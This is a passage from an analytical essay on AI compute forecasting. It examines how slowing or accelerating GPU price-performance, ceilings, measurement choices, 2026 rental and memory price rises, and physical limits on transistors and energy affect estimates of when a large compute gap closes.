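Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, checked whether hardware was still getting cheaper at its usual rate. Over the previous couple of decades, computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years. In the two best sources of recent data she could find, the same improvement took about twelve years. She warned that the data were messy and called her conclusion tentative. The running example's factor of a million is six factors of ten, so closing that gap through lower prices alone would take 24 years at the old rate and 72 at the new one.

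Someone who expects the slowing to continue needs a rate that keeps falling. A simple way to get one is to make each doubling take k times as long as the one before. If the first takes d years, then n doublings take:

**years = d × (kⁿ − 1) / (k − 1)**

The formula divides by zero at k = 1, where the answer is d × n. The table shows 20 doublings, the first of which takes two years.

| k | Total years | Length of the 20th doubling (years) |
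|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 40 | 2 |
| 1.05 | 66 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 115 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 373 | 64 |

If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the slowdown is hard to notice at first. The second doubling takes 2.2 years instead of 2, a difference well within the disagreement between measures of price-performance. But the first ten doublings take 32 years and the next ten take 83. Whether twenty doublings will take 115 years, or 40 at a constant two years each, therefore cannot be determined from a short record of prices.

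If other factors are growing too, the forecaster calculates the doublings that price-performance delivers in t years, log_k(1 + t(k − 1)/d), adds those from spending and algorithms, and finds the year in which the total reaches D. In the running example, if the first price-performance doubling takes 2.06 years and k is 1.1, price-performance alone takes 117 years to close the gap, compared with 41 years without slowing. With all three factors growing, the slowing adds less than a month, because it has little time to build up before the gap closes, when price-performance has completed fewer than three doublings.

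The same rule can make growth accelerate. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, applied it to time horizons in their forecast of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. They started with a doubling time of 4.5 months and gave 40% to 45% probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. They gave 10% to each taking 10% longer, and the rest to a constant doubling time.

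When k is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into d/(1 − k) years. With a 4.5-month start and k = 0.9, that is 45 months, so any target is less than four years away. The date then depends very little on the measured starting point or the size of the gap, which is a good reason to distrust the formula for large gaps. The forecasters revised the model after critics found errors and weaknesses. According to their *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the changes together moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029.

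### Ceilings

With k above 1, price-performance slows but never stops improving, so any gap closes eventually. This is no longer true if the growth rate itself decays exponentially. If growth starts at r doublings a year and the rate halves every h years, then:

**total doublings, ever = r × h / ln 2**

If price-performance starts at 0.5 doublings a year and that rate halves every ten years, it gains only 7.2 doublings in total, a factor of about 150. Half of them come in the first ten years. A gap of 5 doublings takes 17 years to close, compared with 10 at a constant rate, and a gap of 7 takes 51 years, compared with 14. Price-performance alone never reaches the running example's 19.9 doublings unless the rate takes at least 28 years to halve.

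If spending and algorithmic efficiency keep growing at their assumed rates, this ceiling delays the running example by about two months. The delay is longer if all three rates decay together. The wait is 7.5 years if each rate halves every ten years, and 12 years if each halves every five. If each halves every four years, the total falls just short of 19.9 doublings and the gap never closes.

Epoch AI included ceilings in its 2023 model. One limits training spending to a share of world output, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46%. Another limits the total gain from better algorithms, with a median of about 17 doublings. If growth without a limit would reach a level v and the limit is L, the model uses L × (1 − e^(−v/L)) instead of v. The result is 5% below v when v is a tenth of L. When v equals L, it is 37% below, or two-thirds of a doubling, and further growth in v adds less and less.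 A model like this can match the historical trend closely and still level off soon afterwards.

Ceilings on computing per dollar had a large effect in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), which estimated when computers could simulate an individual human brain. For each of 100,000 simulated futures, Sandberg randomly picked a computing requirement and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He then fitted an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, to a random sample of historical data on computing per dollar. Hardware never became good enough in 20% of the futures, or in 51% when he used a different historical dataset.

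He acknowledged that the S-curve was pessimistic, since a rich enough civilisation might pay for vast amounts of computing even if the cost of an operation stopped falling. The fixed budget is pessimistic for the same reason. The 20% and 51% are best used to gauge how much the answer depends on where the curve flattens, which the data available in 2014 could hardly determine.

### Carrying uncertainty through

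Even without a ceiling, the growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023 (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3 years), measured by purchase price and adjusted for number format. At these rates, twenty doublings would take 34 years, with a range of 28 to 46.

That range is probably too narrow because it comes from a trend fitted to only twelve quarters. Price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Twenty doublings would take about 240 years at the slower rate and 20 years at the faster one. Neither extrapolation is sensible, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on which part of an uneven record it uses.

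Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly such errors grow. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it falls at some average rate but each year's surprise permanently changes the level from which later years start. If someone estimates the average rate from m past yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to:

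**τ + τ²/m**

The τ term comes from future surprises, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate. The second term is larger once the forecast covers a longer period than the record. The full formula also includes a multiplier of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which matters mainly for short records.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs fell about 39% a year, which over 20 years would be 14.4 halvings. With 37 past changes as data, the formula gives a typical error of about 2 halvings, or nearly three years of progress. With only five, it gives 4.9 halvings, or almost seven years. Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting costs for 53 technologies from past dates, using only the data before each date, and the errors grew with time roughly as predicted. They also found that surprises in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, which makes errors somewhat larger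 than this simple version implies. Their tests stopped at 20 years, so they don't show that a 40-year extrapolation is safe.

The compute requirement is also uncertain. If the requirement in the running example could be a thousand times lower or higher, the gap is between 10 and 30 doublings. At 1.4 to 2.3 years per doubling, closing it through hardware price-performance alone could take 14 to 69 years. With all three factors growing, the range is 2.9 to 8.8 years. Uncertainty about the requirement then accounts for a difference of about six years, and the hardware slowdown for only about eight months.

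The range of 14 to 69 years combines the lowest gap with the fastest rate and the highest gap with the slowest rate, and either combination is unlikely. If the ranges for the gap and the rate are independent 90% intervals, the combined 90% interval is about 17 to 58 years. AI Impacts encountered the same problem in estimating when a computer as powerful as the brain would cost no more than a human worker. Combining end points gave a range from 14 years ago to 41 years in the future, while using whole distributions reduced the upper end to 22 years. When AI Impacts allowed a much wider range for the brain's computing power, the interval grew to between 31 years ago and 99 years in the future.

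Another reason to use distributions is that the average wait differs from the wait calculated at the average growth rate. Suppose price-performance is equally likely to grow 1.4-fold or 1.1-fold a year. From price-performance gains alone, the running example takes 41 years at the faster rate or 145 at the slower, an average of 93. Averaging the two rates first, in doublings per year, gives 64 years. A single central value therefore tends to hide the slow outcomes, which are the ones of interest in a study of slowing hardware.

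A forecaster runs a simulation many times. Each run draws a compute requirement, a starting level of compute, growth rates and any ceilings, then steps forward until effective compute passes the requirement or the simulated period ends. The forecast probability for each year is the share of runs that have passed the requirement by then. Epoch AI's 2023 model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2084. The median alone would not show how wide this range is, or that it extends much further after 2029 than before it.

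The median date must include runs that never succeed. Among Sandberg's successful runs, the median was 2064 with his main dataset and 2059 with the other. Hardware never sufficed in 51% of the runs with the second dataset, so it has no median date when all runs are counted. Its earlier date among successful runs therefore doesn't make it the more optimistic dataset.

The draws should also reflect how the inputs move together. If each of the three growth rates in the running example could be 30% higher or lower, the wait is roughly 4.9 to 7.2 years when they vary independently and 4.5 to 8.4 years when they rise and fall together. They might well move together, since a disappointing decade for AI could reduce both investment and research. A forecaster can isolate the effect of slower hardware by running the simulation twice, changing only the price-performance draws, and comparing the dates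 draw by draw.

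## Measuring how fast computing gets cheaper

In the running example, price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, doubling every 2.06 years. Published doubling times for GPUs range from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Much of that spread comes from differences in which rated speed researchers use, which price they divide it by, and which chips they include.

### What goes into the figure

Every chip has several rated speeds, one for each number format it supports. Graphics cards traditionally worked with 32-bit numbers (FP32), but neural networks work with less precision, so developers moved to 16-bit numbers (FP16) and later to 8-bit ones. Many chips also have tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that FP16 arithmetic on tensor cores runs about ten times as fast as FP32. That speedup equals about 3.3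 doublings, but a developer gains it only once, when switching formats.

Suppose price-performance in any one number format doubles every 2.46 years, and someone measures a decade's progress using FP32 at the start and tensor FP16 at the end. Better chips contribute 4.1 doublings and the change of format contributes another 3.3, a tenfold gain, so the apparent doubling time is 1.35 years. Keeping up that rate for another decade would take another tenfold gain from formats, which have few bits left to remove. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) of Epoch AI report that Bergal's 2019 estimates of the doubling time were 4.4 years for FP32, 3.0 for FP16, and 1.8 for FP16 with a multiplication and an addition fused into one step, the last based on nine data points.

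In its 2026 series, Epoch AI avoids the problem by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit then scores the same in both. But a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit gets more FLOP per dollar, and this measure leaves out that gain. If we assume that developers halved the width of their numbers between early 2023 and the end of 2025, their FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 1.1 years, rather than every 1.7 years as Epoch found.

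These are peak speeds from specification sheets. They don't distort a trend as long as programs achieve a constant share of the peak, known as utilisation. If peak price-performance doubles every 2.46 years while utilisation falls from 40% to 30% over four years, realised price-performance doubles only every 3.3 years. If utilisation instead rises from 30% to 40% over those four years, realised price-performance doubles in just under two years.

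Speed per chip has grown faster than speed per dollar because the best chips have become more expensive. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2026 paper by Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson, which found that FP16 speed on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. According to Epoch, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 of 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over those nine years, speed therefore doubled every 1.2 years and speed per dollar every 1.7 years.

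A chip also needs a server around it, and price comparisons differ in whether they include it. Epoch's 2026 series counts only the price of the accelerator card or module, while another Epoch AI comparison divides the price of a DGX, Nvidia's ready-made server with eight GPUs, by eight. The two methods give different doubling times when chip prices and other server costs grow at different rates. Suppose a chip's price rises from $30,000 to $37,500 over two years while its speed grows 2.5-fold. Counting the chip alone, price-performance doubles in two years. Including server and networking costs that rise from $10,000 to $20,000 per chip lengthens the doubling time to 2.5 years.

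Inflation matters less. In the 2026 series, performance per dollar grows 45% a year before adjusting for inflation and 49% after, which changes the doubling time by under seven weeks. The adjusted rate is higher because older prices are higher in today's money. A forecaster who multiplies the adjusted rate by growth in unadjusted spending counts inflation as extra computing, though at recent rates this adds only about 0.04 doublings a year.

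### The measured trends

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged two earlier collections into a set of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They left out older cards, which predate general-purpose computing on GPUs, and used FP32 speeds in their main analysis. Across the whole set, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13). For the 57 that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in a given month, it doubled every 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52).

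Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred an estimate of about 2.5 years to the machine-learning figure, although the latter seems the natural choice for an AI forecast and is almost identical to the running example's rate. With only 26 chips, they could not statistically distinguish the faster machine-learning trend from the general one. They also suspected that part of it came from laboratories moving from middling cards to the best available, which a laboratory can do only once. For the 91 GPUs with usable FP16 data, they found a doubling time of about 2.3 years, again not significantly different from the general trend, so holding the number format fixed makes little difference in their data.

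Epoch's later estimates of price-performance growth were somewhat higher than the trend for the best chips, at about 30% and 37% a year, or doubling times of 2.6 and 2.2 years.

Epoch AI's 2026 series switches from measuring the chips on offer to measuring the chips people bought. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divides the total performance of all the chips sold, across 24 types, by what buyers spent on them, so a chip that few people bought hardly affects the result. The 1.7-year doubling time is equivalent to growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

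The average price-performance of the chips people buy can rise much faster than that of the best chip available. In early 2024, Amazon's Trainium2 already offered 4.2 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, but buyers spent only about $60 million on it that quarter. By the end of 2025, the best chip was Google's TPU v6e, at 5.9 times the same H100 baseline, or 40% better than Trainium2. Average price-performance grew almost two and a half times over the same period.

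The prices of those chips are also not all comparable. Google and Amazon make chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its large profit. This partly explains why the TPU v6e appears to give 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as a GB300. An outside customer would probably not have got the TPU at Google's cost.

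The table shows how long the running example's gap of 19.9 doublings would take to close under each of the main trends. These waits are calculated from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The last column also includes the example's usual growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency.

| Trend | Doubling time (years) | Wait from price-performance alone (years) | Wait with all three factors (years) |
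|---|---|---|---|
| Best GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.95 | 59 | 6.1 |
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.46 | 49 | 6.0 |
| Machine-learning GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.07 | 41 | 5.9 |
| Average purchase, 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 35 | 5.7 |

The choice of trend moves the answer by 24 years if only prices are changing, and by about five months if everything is.

### Flat stretches between generations

Price-performance improves in steps, mostly when a new generation of chips arrives. Between generations, buyers keep ordering much the same chip at much the same price. The H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, but even with inflation included, its performance per dollar rose only about 8% a year. The big gains came when Blackwell chips replaced it. The averages below are based on Epoch's spending figures for each chip.

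| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Spring 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Late 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Spring 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Late 2025 | 2.33 | 79% |

Someone fitting a trend in mid-2024 could reasonably have concluded that computing had almost stopped getting cheaper. A year later the average had doubled.

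US export rules caused some of the flatness in price-performance before mid-2024. In 2024 Nvidia began selling the H20, a chip with reduced performance that it designed for China to comply with those rules. The H20 gave about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. Average price-performance rose 6% between early 2023 and spring 2024 with the H20 included, and 15% without it. A forecaster interested in American developers has good reason to exclude the H20.

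The same thing may be happening again. Blackwell already made up most purchases by the fourth quarter of 2025, and the average rose only 2% or 3% from the third quarter. It could stay nearly flat until the next generation, Vera Rubin, takes a large share, so a year or so of little growth would be weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. A new generation that arrived late, or offered a smaller improvement than the last one did, would be stronger evidence.

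Comparing chips several generations apart avoids mistaking a temporary pause for a long-term trend. Over the nine years from the P100 to the GB300, the doubling time was 1.7 years, the same as in the sales-weighted series. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because the P100 came before tensor cores, which brought a one-time gain.

### Rents rose in 2026

Epoch's purchase series stops at the end of 2025. In 2026, companies that rent their chips found computing becoming more expensive.

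Rental prices are hard to observe because many deals are private. The research firm SemiAnalysis polls buyers and "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and tracks terms from on-demand hire to five-year contracts, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. For the H100, it also combines survey answers with advertised prices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes rules that reject implausible jumps and carry the last price forward for a limited time when a source stops reporting. These rules stop one bad listing from moving the index, but they may delay recording a real jump.

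The sharpest dated price change for a single chip comes from another index, the Ornn Compute Price Index. The investor Tunguz reports that the price of an hour on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. The B200's premium over the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80, so the H200's price rose too, from about $2.03 to $3.15. A dollar spent on B200 time therefore bought less than half as much computing as it had six weeks earlier, a loss of 1.1 doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the rate Epoch found for purchases.

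Other indices moved less. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to Silicon Data's competing indices, puts the B200's rise in March at 24%. It also reports that by late May Silicon Data's H100 index had risen gradually to $2.64 an hour, while Ornn's had jumped to about $3.20 and then fallen to $2.63. The height of that peak is uncertain, because LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* gives a record of $2.94 on 25 May for Ornn's H100 derivatives product. It puts one-year contracts at about $2.35 in March.

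These figures suggest that rents rose during the first half of 2026, steeply for the B200 and more modestly for the H100. They aren't enough to calculate a precise growth rate, because a spot price and a one-year contract are different products.

Advertised prices later in the year were still high. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks listings from 75 providers. The median for a group of chips from 2020 to 2023, including the A100, H100 and H200, rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Chips normally rent for less as they age, and the median for an older group fell 40% over the same period. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but that comparison is nearly useless for measuring rent inflation, because most of the chips in the group were barely or not yet on the market in October 2024.

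Rents can rise while purchase price-performance improves because chip owners may not pass their savings on to renters. Suppose an old chip costs $30,000 and rents for $2 an hour, and a new one costs $45,000 and does 3.5 times as much work. Someone buying the new chip gets 2.3 times as much performance per dollar. If demand for computing exceeds supply, customers may bid the old chip up to $2.60 an hour, and the new one will then rent for as much as $9.10. Renters now get 23% less computing per dollar than before. Owners keep the extra profit until enough new chips come into service to bring rents down, or until the manufacturer raises its prices.

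Epoch's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which would produce this pattern. Epoch's purchase series would also be slow to show a shortage, because it counts chips when they are sold, even if they then wait months for a data centre, and uses a single price throughout for most chips. A developer that owns its chips doesn't pay the higher rental price, but while it trains on them it forgoes the income from renting them out at that price.

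A shortage is better treated as a change in the starting level than as a new growth rate. If rental prices stayed 1.1 doublings higher permanently, the wait in the running example would lengthen by about four months with all three factors growing, or by 2.3 years with price-performance alone. Extrapolating the six-week rise would give no date, because computing would keep getting more expensive.

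### When memory and networking set the limit

A chip running a language model often spends most of its time waiting for data. To produce one token, it reads the model's parameters from memory and performs about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* reports that an H100's memory supplies 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If each parameter takes up one byte, the chip can do about 6.7 trillion operations a second this way, roughly 0.3% of its rated 8-bit speed.

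Serving 300 users together avoids this, since the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. But each user's conversation has its own cache of intermediate results, which the chip has to keep in memory and read separately. Caches grow with the length of the text, so with long texts, memory fills up before the arithmetic units are busy.

FLOP/s can understate an improvement. The H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as the H100, so a series based on FLOP/s shows no gain, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it 43% faster. Over longer periods, FLOP/s has instead overstated improvement for work that depends on memory. Epoch AI found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years. At those rates, arithmetic speed becomes 20 times as high in ten years, and memory bandwidth only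 about 5 times. FLOP/s per dollar would then overstate the improvement for such work by a factor of nearly four, other things being equal.

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index to measure how well chips run trained models (*Our latest work*). *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026).

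By this measure a GB300 equals eight H200s, a much bigger advantage than its peak 8-bit speed suggests. At an assumed price 1.6 times the H200's, it would offer five times the inference capacity per dollar, compared with 2.3 times the peak performance per dollar in Epoch's purchase data. The inference capacity of the world's stock of chips also grew faster than its peak 8-bit compute, 4.6-fold compared with 2.6-fold, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026).

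Memory alone does not explain a factor of eight. NVIDIA attributes the GB300's performance as an agent server partly to a fast network that lets 72 GPUs work as one, and partly to 4-bit and 8-bit formats. It claims the GB300 can serve up to 20 times as many simultaneous agents per megawatt as the H200. This claim can't confirm or contradict Epoch's figure, because it is a manufacturer's best case, measured relative to power use, on requests averaging only about 27,000 tokens.

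The index calculates what hardware could do and ignores how mature the software is. iXBT reports that when Epoch checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. Comparisons between chips still hold if every chip falls short by half, but the factor of eight is too high if software for the newest chips lags. The next improvement also looks smaller, since Epoch's model estimates that a Vera Rubin GPU is only about 2.2 times as good as a GB300. Extrapolating from the jump to Blackwell would therefore overestimate future gains, the opposite of the mid-2024 mistake.

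Inference figures depend heavily on how quickly each user wants an answer. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes a test in which a Vera Rubin system serving 1,536 requests at once produced 48,929 tokens a second, or about 32 per user. With five requests, the same class of system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. Total output differs by a factor of 61, or 5.9 doublings, which is about ten years of hardware progress at 49% a year. A trend in inference cost is of little use unless the measurements hold response speed and text length fixed.

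This matters most for the cost of running AI systems. Large pre-training runs process many tokens together and reuse each parameter many times, so FLOP/s describes them better, although the network between chips can still slow them down. Post-training is in between because, when developers reward a model for solving problems, the model first has to generate its attempts, which is inference. As post-training takes a larger share of compute, FLOP/s per dollar becomes a less reliable guide to the cost of training too.

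### Matching the measure to the forecast

A forecaster should use the price the developer will pay and the kind of performance the work requires, measured in the same unit as the compute gap.

| Forecast | Price to use | Performance to use |
|---|---|---|
| When a large developer can afford a training run of a given size | Purchase price of the whole system, averaged over what such developers buy | Realised FLOP/s in the format used for training |
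| When a company that rents its chips can afford that run | Rent on a contract about as long as the project | The same |
| How many copies of a trained system a budget can run | Purchase price or rent, whichever the operator pays | Requests served at a fixed response speed and text length |
| How prices will change over decades | Purchase prices across several chip generations | Peak speed in one format, or adjusted for format |

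One-time gains from smaller number formats or a switch to the best chips reduce the gap and should stay out of the growth rate.

The training run in the running example would cost about $107 billion. Only a very large buyer of chips could spend that much, so purchase price-performance suits the example better than rental price-performance. The assumed growth in price-performance, 1.4-fold a year, is between the 1.33-fold in the long GPU record and the 1.49-fold in recent purchases.

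## Whether the price trend will continue

The running example assumes that price-performance keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, which would require chipmakers to keep finding gains as large as past ones. Some past gains came from methods that work repeatedly, such as shrinking transistors, but others came from methods that soon run out, such as using shorter number formats.

### Where past gains came from

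When the number format stays the same, smaller transistors explain much of the progress. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. In that model, transistor size and the number of processing cores explain almost all the growth in 32-bit speed. Chipmakers can repeat this gain with each new manufacturing process until transistors reach a minimum size.

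Shorter number formats can provide only limited further gains. Each halving of a format's width roughly doubles a chip's rated speed. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic takes two halvings, which leaves at most two more, to 2 bits and then 1, and nobody knows whether developers could train large models in such short formats. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, mixes formats from 16-bit down to 4-bit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calculates that this mixing nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and calls continued narrowing implausible.

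Further specialising circuits would also bring limited gains. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. If a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, the figure is about 49,000, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Removing all the overhead would therefore allow about ten times as many operations with the same transistors, but would leave nothing to control the multipliers or supply them with data.

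Packaging, which joins several chips and stacks of memory into one unit, can keep improving. But each added piece costs money, so performance per unit rises faster than performance per dollar.

Finally, the seller's profit affects the price. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026), so production costs are about a quarter of the price. Cutting the margin to 50% would halve the price, and selling at cost would halve it again.

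| Source of gain | Can it recur? | Rough room left (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller and stacked transistors | Yes, up to a physical limit | 4.3 to 6.6 |
| Shorter number formats | No | 2 from 16-bit to 4-bit, at most 2 more |
| Specialised circuits | No | At most 3.3 |
| Other packaging | Yes, at extra cost | No estimate |
| Lower seller's margin | No | At most 2 |

The range for transistors comes from a 2021 analysis by a writer called Veedrac, whom Epoch AI cites. Veedrac thought density could improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well manufacturers can stack circuits. The estimated gains add up to at most 16 doublings, fewer than the running example's 19.9, and even that total is too high because the gains partly overlap.

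### Limits on transistor size and energy

Epoch AI's model also predicts that the performance of the best GPUs will level off between 2027 and 2035, at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The model assumes that transistors shrink at their past rate until they reach a limit, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Designers can then still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until this also reaches a limit. The median simulation reaches the first limit in 2030 and the second in 2033.

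Chips have already entered that range. Nvidia rates its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card from 2025, at about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The H100 reaches almost 10¹⁵ in 16-bit, but it uses tensor cores, which the model excludes, so its speed doesn't disprove the ceiling. However, the ceiling is of little use for predicting performance in the arithmetic that AI developers use.

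The transistor sizes in the model are also partly labels that don't match physical dimensions. On a "3 nanometre" process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart, and in the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, this distance shrinks only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the length and width of a transistor both shrank by that proportion, density would rise just 1.6-fold, or 0.7 doublings. Ho and colleagues consider much smaller transistors physically possible, so the roadmap's forecast may be too pessimistic.

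Converting the ceiling into FLOP per dollar requires more assumptions. In the discussion under *Predicting GPU Performance*, the researchers say they wanted to forecast FLOP/s per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate. They give a limit of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, but that is roughly the total a card would perform in three years, so it is right only if a card costs a dollar. At $5,000 a card, the limit is about 2 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, only 2.2 to 5.6 doublings above the level in Epoch's 2023 forecasting model.

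Energy sets a separate limit. Ho and colleagues estimate how little energy an operation could use with CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips. Switching a transistor reliably takes between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and a 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Charging the wires between them also takes energy, equal to:

**capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²**

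At mid-range values, the wires use about as much energy as the transistors. After sampling all the ranges, Ho and colleagues get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for the limit. They assume that energy per operation rises with the square of the number's bit width, so this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. That is about 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 more doublings. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

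Electricity is still a small part of the cost. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But if chips became ten times cheaper without becoming more efficient, the total cost would fall only by a factor of 5.5, from $33,000 to $6,000. GPUs' energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate it would reach the central estimate of its limit around 2044.

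The energy limit rules out one of the waits in the running example, the 41 years needed to close the gap when only price-performance improves, at 1.4-fold a year. Even if chips were free and as efficient as the central estimate allows, spending Grok 4's assumed budget of $490 million entirely on electricity would buy only about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, a hundredth of the requirement. In 4-bit arithmetic it would buy about a sixth of the requirement. The price trend would therefore have to break before the gap closed, unless electricity became much cheaper or chips moved beyond ordinary CMOS. If spending and algorithms also grow, price-performance doubles only 2.9 times before the gap closes, which is well within the energy limit.

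### Factories, wafers and research budgets

Shrinking transistors may stop being worthwhile for chipmakers before it becomes physically impossible. Rock's law is a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. If a new factory can make twice as many transistors as one built two years earlier, the factory cost per transistor still halves every four years. If output per factory instead takes four years to double, the factory cost per transistor stops falling.

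Higher prices for wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips, can have the same effect. If a new process fits 30% more transistors on a wafer that costs 50% more, each transistor costs 15% more, though it may still be faster or use less power. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that transistor density at the best available price stagnated more than a decade ago, while the highest density available at any price kept growing exponentially.

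GPU price-performance did not stagnate in the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price Performance* found that it doubled about every 2.5 years up to 2021. One likely reason is that the wafer accounts for only part of a GPU's price, especially when the seller's margin is high. More expensive wafers could therefore slow improvement in price-performance without stopping it.

Chip research also depends on sales. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) cites an argument that companies invest in research because they expect to produce more in future. If AI developers stopped increasing their spending, chipmakers would have less reason to pay for the next process or design, so price-performance gains might slow at the same time. Spending has not stopped growing yet. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*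 (Shilov, 2026) reports another record quarter for the company. Even flat sales at that level could fund a lot of research, although each improvement might cost more than the last.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory chips have already made AI hardware more expensive. DRAM is the working memory of ordinary computers, and AI chips use a stacked version called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM needs roughly four times the wafer area of the same amount of ordinary DRAM, so making more HBM leaves less wafer area for ordinary DRAM.

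Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce, the research firm behind those figures, forecast a further rise of 90% to 95% for the next quarter in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) gives rises of about 80%, 40% and 20% for the remaining quarters of 2026, the last of them a forecast. Together, the four rises for 2026 would make prices almost six times as high in a year.

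The average buyer probably paid less than that. DRAM industry revenue grew from $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to more than $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Unless manufacturers shipped less memory, average prices rose at most 3.6-fold over those three quarters, while the reported price increases compound to 4.8-fold. HBM prices are less volatile, and some large buyers have long-term contracts that cap what they pay.

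Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell shows the effect on AI hardware clearly because its price rose while its performance stayed the same. The New Indian Express reports that the card cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 by August 2026. Its performance per dollar therefore fell by almost half, a loss of 0.9 doublings before adjusting for inflation.

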